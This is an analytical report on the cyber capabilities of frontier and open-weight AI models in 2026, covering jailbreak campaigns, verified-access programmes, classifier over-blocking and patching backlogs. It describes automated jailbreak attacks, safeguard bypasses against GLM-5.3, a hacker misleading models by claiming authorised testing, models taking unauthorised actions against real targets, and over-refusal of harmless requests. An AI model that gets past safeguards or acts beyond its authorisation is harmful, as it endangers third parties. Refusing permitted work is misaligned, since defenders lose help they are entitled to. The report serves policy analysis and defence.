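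Franco (2026), who heads an AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reached a much less favourable conclusion about Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, finding that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". His automated campaign used four families of jailbreak to pursue 7,826 harmful goals in ten safety categories. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a panel of three other models checked each apparent success. Because the campaign covered many kinds of harm, the finding does not show how often an attacker could get Mythos-level cyber help from Fable 5. It does fit the expectation that an attacker who makes enough attempts will get past a model that refuses most of them.

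### What counts as a serious jailbreak

Some disputes about robustness are about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker who specialises in AI claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic denied that the result was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

In its account of the June shutdown, Anthropic distinguished three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets the model to do something probably harmless that the classifiers block only because of the safety margin. A narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. By this classification, the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported was minor. Anthropic thought it probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it aims to find the serious ones before attackers do. It receives outside reports through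 a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers submit security flaws, and has set up a team to watch the main reporting channels at all hours.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, or from informational to critical. The rating depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different attacks does it help with?
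- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn about it?

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets a 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

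The scale sensibly focuses on the harm a jailbreak adds, but it also lets a developer acknowledge a bypass and still rate it as unimportant. Reviewers may raise a rating above the calculated score but may not lower it, which limits how far a developer can play a problem down. It still matters who decides what attackers could already do. Anthropic later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If it was using this scale, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated high or lower.

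### A checked identity is not a checked purpose

An attacker with a verified account can get around most of these restrictions. An identity check gives investigators a name, makes it harder for a banned user to return and probably deters people who fear prosecution, but it reveals little about what the user intends to do.

Developers collect evidence of an applicant's purpose, such as their employer or past security work, but they have only the applicant's word about future use. Whether a security test is legitimate also depends on the target. A tester with permission to attack one company's network commits a crime by attacking another company's network without permission. Verifying a person or organisation does not establish whether each target's owner has agreed. In the May example, OpenAI's specialised model prepared an attack on a web address although nothing in the request showed that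 the user had permission.

Giving access only to verified users with honest purposes does not guarantee safety. AISI, a government body, has a legitimate reason to test models without their usual safeguards, but the models it was testing in July took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

### How the wrong person gets verified access

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main protection | Remaining weakness |
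|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | The identity is right, but somebody else is using it | Phishing-resistant login and short-lived keys | An attacker may control the user's own computer |
| Insider | Identity and employer are right, but the purpose changes | Background checks and monitoring | Misuse can resemble the insider's job |
| False application | The identity may be real, but the stated purpose is a lie | Evidence that outsiders can check | Lower tiers require less of it |
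| Resold access | An approved customer lets others use the model | Limits on users and on products built with the model | The developer may not see who gives the instructions |

OpenAI recognises several of these dangers. Its Astra safeguards must cover threats including account compromise, use outside an approved scope and "compromised trusted identities". It also restricts access for high-risk entities and places, but names none of them in the Astra system card.

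Both companies require phishing-resistant login for their more permissive access, but it helps less if an attacker has already taken over the computer where the real user is logged in. Anthropic's device rules apply only to its upper tiers, so an independent researcher with Defense Access may be using a personal laptop. That tier does not allow exploit development, which limits the damage from such a takeover.

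Small risks add up across users, as they do across repeated attempts. About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June, and each can have up to 25 users under Specialized Access. If every organisation filled its places, 5,000 people would hold the most permissive access. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen or misused in a year. The developer could then expect about five such cases a year, and the chance of having none would be below 1%. Smaller groups and better account security would reduce the number, but a programme that reaches thousands of defenders has to plan for some stolen or misused accounts.

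Insiders are harder to stop because login rules don't block people who are entitled to log in. The background checks that Anthropic requires in its upper tiers find past misconduct more easily than they predict future misconduct. Monitoring may catch a change in behaviour, such as a tester who begins attacking an unfamiliar target, but a red team's ordinary requests already look like an attack. Monitoring is therefore least effective in the tiers where a mistake could do the most damage.

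A dishonest applicant can apply under a real name with an invented purpose, or through a company created in order to apply. Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access make this harder, though a patient criminal group or an intelligence agency could meet some of them. Anthropic asks for less evidence for Defense Access, and its two-day target for a decision leaves little time to investigate.

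Resale can happen openly, when a firm builds the model into a product, or secretly, when an approved user lends or sells access to an account. Anthropic addresses open resale by refusing products that let customers instruct the model. OpenAI lets companies that serve many people attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI describes the identifier as optional. Secret resale may cause unusual patterns of use, but a careful seller could keep the volume close to normal.

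Retained data helps developers investigate after a failure. Anthropic keeps records for 30 days by default, which lets staff reconstruct what an account did, but the records may be gone if an intrusion is discovered months later. Customers exempt from the default leave even less data. OpenAI says its monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model works within its promises not to retain some customers' data. For those customers, it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

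OpenAI has published refusal rates but no comparable test results for verification. The Astra system card describes the account rules and restrictions for verified users, but it doesn't estimate how often a false applicant would pass or how quickly OpenAI would detect a stolen account. These numbers matter because, in the earlier invented filter example, strict defaults lost their advantage once verified accounts sent about 4% of the malicious requests.

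### What strict defaults cost defenders

Classifiers block some of defenders' work by mistake and some because the developer intends them to. Anthropic's July description of Fable 5's classifiers shows how much of this blocking is intentional.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of physical equipment, hiding from security software | Block |
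| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red-teaming, bug bounties, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

The high-risk category includes the daily work of many security professionals. Anthropic acknowledged that even the prohibited category includes techniques defenders use regularly, but it prohibits them because they help attackers much more. It also wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could find, but not the very complex ones that usually take a top expert to find. Defenders therefore lose the best public model's help with the flaws that are hardest to find by other means.

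This division affects the published error rates. In its account of Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks a use it was not meant to block. The figure therefore leaves out penetration testers who are refused help despite having a client's written permission. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, which helps people with plainly harmless requests. But Anthropic also kept a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, and Fable 5.1's classifiers still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

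Fable 5's safeguards initially caught some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, presumably because of the biology safeguards. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists user bug reports, including a refusal to edit a security architect's résumé. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic fixed at least the protein question, but the résumé case shows that the vocabulary of a profession can trigger a filter meant for criminals.

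More serious cases involve defensive work that Anthropic lists as harmless, including incident response and malware analysis. Commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff when they were investigating a real intrusion that same month, and by October Anthropic was warning that analysing malware could trigger its classifiers.

How much the restrictions hinder legitimate users depends on the task, as the student competition showed for older models. With Astra, the largest measured effect is on unverified defenders who need proof-of-concept exploits, because the model completes almost none of those requests by default but most of them under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned in its announcement before the release that Astra's checks could slow or stop legitimate work with no obvious connection to security, including long tasks that an agent carries out alone.

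Some refusals that only delay an attacker stop a defender altogether. An attacker has good reason to rephrase the request or open another account. A security engineer at a hospital is more likely to give up or look for another tool, and may have no time to apply for verification during an emergency. If she keeps rephrasing, her behaviour starts to resemble an attacker's, and OpenAI treats repeated attempts at some advanced tasks as a reason to restrict an account.

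## How long does the advantage last once similar models are available elsewhere?

An attacker who can't get past one company's default restrictions or into a verified account can use another developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic check users and block requests on their own servers, so their limits apply only to their own customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, where its developer can't block requests or close accounts. They can also remove much of the training that makes the model refuse.

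Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew the strongest conclusion from this, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. His main example was a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker said he was doing authorised security testing, and in more than 1,000 sessions OpenAI's model flagged one policy violation and Anthropic's flagged nine. Uren thought an open-weight model could have done the same job by June. The case fits OpenAI's concession that mid-range models already help criminals, but it has little bearing on attacks that only the best models make possible.

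Both companies expect the capability to spread. On 2 June Anthropic forecast that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have Mythos-class models, which they could release without safeguards against misuse. The first such model came sooner, in August, when the Chinese developer Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3. Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, it trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also made the weights public.

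On 29 September, less than four months after Anthropic predicted that many companies would catch up, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 is only one model, but a single open-weight release is enough to put a capability within everyone's reach. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

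Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if people distrust open models. The personal blog post *a year to fix security*, published on jyn.dev in September, points out this interest but agrees with the warning. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several researchers measured the gap between open-weight and frontier models in 2026, but they compared different things. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models from the first half of the year. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) places GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber skill from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?*,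 a post on the online forum LessWrong, draws on 17 benchmarks of various skills.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks and practice networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open and closed models on various benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

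AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests of models from 2025, so it had narrowed. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, an open model repeated the Mythos jump within about five months.

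Raschka compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, that was Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The 93-day figure is the age of the best freely available capability. The 64-day figure is more relevant to defenders because it is how long Fable 5.1 was available before anyone could download a model of its general level. Other well-known open models were 71 to 175 days behind when released.

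### Why the gap to a restricted model may differ

Hacking skill has spread to open-weight models more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months in general ability from January to May 2026, and an estimated gap of six to seven months in cyber skill in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the October estimate, so the cyber gap may have changed.

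The gap also varies between cybersecurity skills. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws from a description and the source code, GLM-5.3 led with 84.5%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where models turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.5% for Sol and 100% for Astra. These scores are listed on jyn.dev, and Z.ai and OpenAI disagree on the exact numbers. By these figures, open models had caught up in reproducing flaws but still trailed well behind in exploiting them. Defenders with the best restricted model have their clearest lead in exploitation, the skill that both companies restrict most tightly.

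Public tests probably overstate the ability of open models. The LessWrong post puts the gap on private benchmarks at nearly twice the gap on public ones. Developers can train on public test material, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. ExploitBench and CyberGym both use flaws that are already public.

The length of the advantage also depends on when defenders get access. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, but Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview about nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, so their lead over attackers was correspondingly longer than a comparison with public models suggests. With Astra the order was reversed. Most approved defenders waited two months for GPT-6 Cyber, so any head start they had in advanced exploit work began late.

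For people without verified access, the gap may already have closed or reversed. Fable hands flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, whereas an open-weight model answers them itself. An attacker would have little reason to try to get past Fable's classifiers for a task that GLM-5.3 can do. Unverified defenders have the same alternative, as Hugging Face's staff found in July. AISI also reported that the open models it tested were much cheaper to run. An attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

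### The usable head start

A lead over attackers protects people only if defenders finish their repairs before it runs out. The usable head start is what remains of the gap after that work:

usable head start = gap − (time to verify defenders + time to find flaws + time to fix and deploy)

As an illustration with invented durations, if verification takes one month, finding flaws takes one month, and fixing them and installing the fixes takes three, the work lasts five months. A gap of 6.5 months, the middle of Lee and Barry's range, would leave 1.5 months to spare. With a gap of 3 months, about what Raschka found, attackers would have a comparable model for two months while the flaws were still open. Anthropic dates Mythos Preview to five months before its post on GLM-5.3, and a gap of that length would leave no time to spare.

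The result changes a good deal from one kind of defender to another. All the durations below are invented, and all are in months.

| Defender | Verify | Find | Fix and deploy | Left from a gap of 6.5 | Left from a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Already verified | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Runs its own software on its own servers | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
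| Runs industrial equipment it can seldom switch off | 1 | 1 | 12 | −7.5 | −11 |

Faster approval helps less than faster installation. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, so verification may take almost no time, but in the example this saves at most one of the five months. The five-month total also overstates the delay somewhat, because a team can install its first fixes while still looking for other flaws.

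Deploying a fix is the most dangerous stage of patching, because the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once attackers have an open model that can do this, a flaw may be easier to exploit from the day its fix appears in public code until users install the update.

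### Do the repairs keep pace?

Anthropic's reports allow a partial test. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company described checking, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck. It did not say how many the partners had patched.

More detail is available for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. It publishes the results on a dashboard last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

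| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings straight to maintainers without the outside review, so the reported findings are not a subset of the confirmed ones. Anthropic says the confirmed group includes flaws that a maintainer will probably choose not to fix and duplicates of known bugs.

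As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The patched share roughly doubled by November, from 6% to 12%. But the backlog also grew, because Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws over those months and maintainers patched only 532 more. At that pace, the 4,458 reported flaws still without a patch in November would take nearly four years to clear. This projection is crude, because many of the reports were recent and some describe bugs that need no repair.

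VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer repairs. The company, which sells data on software flaws, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Its researcher, Patrick Garrity, found that since early September the total number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000 and the number marked as fixed by 15. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the rest of the ledger: 4,866 findings that maintainers had received but not fixed, 193 that Anthropic had yet to report, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals.

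VulnCheck's count of 217 patched flaws and Anthropic's count of 629 cover the same programme on the same date. According to *Glasswing*, a German commentary (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic counts a finding as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer ever replied. VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The larger number is the better estimate of how many flaws have a patch, but neither number measures how many patches have been installed. Neither can be compared with the 10,000 flaws from June, because Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without an entry in the ledger. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of about 0.6%, but this compares finished repairs with a list of suspected flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed only about 17%.

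Garrity's criticism of the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the first 29,000 candidates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Repairs were therefore slow partly because some reports didn't deserve urgent attention. Cornelißen's own small scanning project checks every finding before reporting it, which limits how many flaws it can report, but maintainers have fixed 80%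 of the 120 it has reported.

Garrity found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers had exploited. He took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. We would expect the same result if defenders had repaired the important flaws first, so we can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

Patch installation is harder to observe. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. That happens to match the period in the example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, during which the finder keeps the details private so that the maintainer can prepare a fix. A short period makes sense if attackers can find the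 same flaw themselves, but it puts more pressure on volunteer maintainers who already have a backlog.

### What attackers were using by the autumn

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers using cheap open models and resold access to AI models. Attackers who use open models avoid the access restrictions entirely, while those who buy resold access get past them under someone else's name, as they do with the stolen and shared accounts that worry both companies. The trade in access suggests that commercial models still offer some attackers something that open ones do not, although part of the attraction may be that buyers don't have to run the model themselves.

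Attackers had used open models before then. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Running a capable model has also become affordable. The writer at jyn.dev estimated that GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and faster version of GLM-5.3, would run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000.

How much this matters is in dispute. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's early October argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He had expected a leak to accelerate existing risks and cause more incidents, but not to create a new kind of disaster. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little evidence of change. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called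 "Black October", followed later that month. Lambert mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He stressed that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone who buys Epoch AI's $1,000 Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get victims to visit the page that contains it.

If Lambert is right, closing the gap does less damage than Anthropic feared in April, and restrictions that keep it open prevent less damage. His argument therefore weakens the case for strict defaults as well as the case for alarm. But defenders account for part of the surge in newly disclosed flaws, and a month or two of public reports is a short time to judge what attackers have done with a new tool, because intrusions often come to light late.

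### What a short delay is worth

Supporters of restricted access can reply that a delay has value even when the usable head start is negative, because the formula gives the date on which the last repair is finished and many organisations install theirs well before then. In the example, if organisations install the fixes at a steady rate over the three months, a gap of 3 months leaves one month for installation after verification and discovery, so a third of the organisations are protected before attackers catch up. A gap of 4 months would protect two thirds of them, and a gap of 5 months all of them.

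Each extra month of advantage helps defenders a great deal when the advantage lasts between two and five months. It helps much less below two months, because defenders have not installed any fixes yet and the delay only postpones attacks. Beyond five months, it adds nothing for the flaws already found, though defenders could use the time to look for more. Installation is also uneven in practice. Large companies tend to update early, while hospitals and water utilities, which the restrictions are partly meant to protect, tend to be in the last third to update.

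A post on jyn.dev reaches a similar position from the opposite starting point. It warns that Glasswing and Daybreak "are running out of time" and that deploying fixes is the hard part, but it still supports restricting the strongest models to approved users rather than banning them outright, which would take away defenders' best tool. It also argues that banning downloads of GLM-5.3-flash would achieve little, because copies would reappear on file-sharing sites.

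### Does each new model reopen the gap?

Developers can also reply that the gap reopens when they release new models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on 4 November, and five days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2, together with Mythos 5.2 for verified users. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 was far behind Astra on ExploitBench as soon as Astra came out. By jyn.dev's estimate, an open model at Astra's level is likely by September 2027. Defenders a developer has already verified can start using each new model immediately, so later rounds of trusted access are shorter than the first.

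Newer models can renew the advantage for defenders who keep up with fixes. Each new model gives them a lead only on flaws and attacks that earlier models could not handle, and attackers can still use everything the open models already provide. An organisation that has not installed the spring's fixes gains little from a better scanner in the autumn, which will mainly add to its list of unfixed flaws.

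Frequent releases make it difficult to keep up. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, about 12 and 10 weeks apart. If even a verified team takes four months to find flaws, fix them and deploy the patches, the next round begins before the last one ends. This would fit with the maintainers' growing backlog. Developers could shorten the cycle by using the new model more for writing and testing patches, as many Glasswing partners already do, and less for finding further flaws.

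### Private code first

Even without a better model, defenders can examine source code and internal systems that attackers can't see. A company that runs its software only on its own servers can also fix it without publishing a patch that attackers could study or waiting for users to install an update. In the table above, such a company finishes in time even with a gap of only three months.

Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes. That is far more than the 629 patches in open-source projects, though an issue in a company's systems may be much less serious than a flaw in a widely used program. The gap is still consistent with their different circumstances, since the people who receive reports inside Anthropic work for the company that wants the problems fixed, while an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer with a day job. Anyone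 running an open model can also read the open-source code.

Keeping source code private protects less once the program is distributed. Attackers can reverse-engineer a browser, phone app or industrial controller that they have bought or downloaded, and Astra's results on compiled programs suggest how well models can now do that. Most companies also build their private systems on open-source components. A bank that has fixed all its own code must still wait for volunteers to fix the libraries it uses, then install each patch before someone with an open model uses the patch to develop an exploit.
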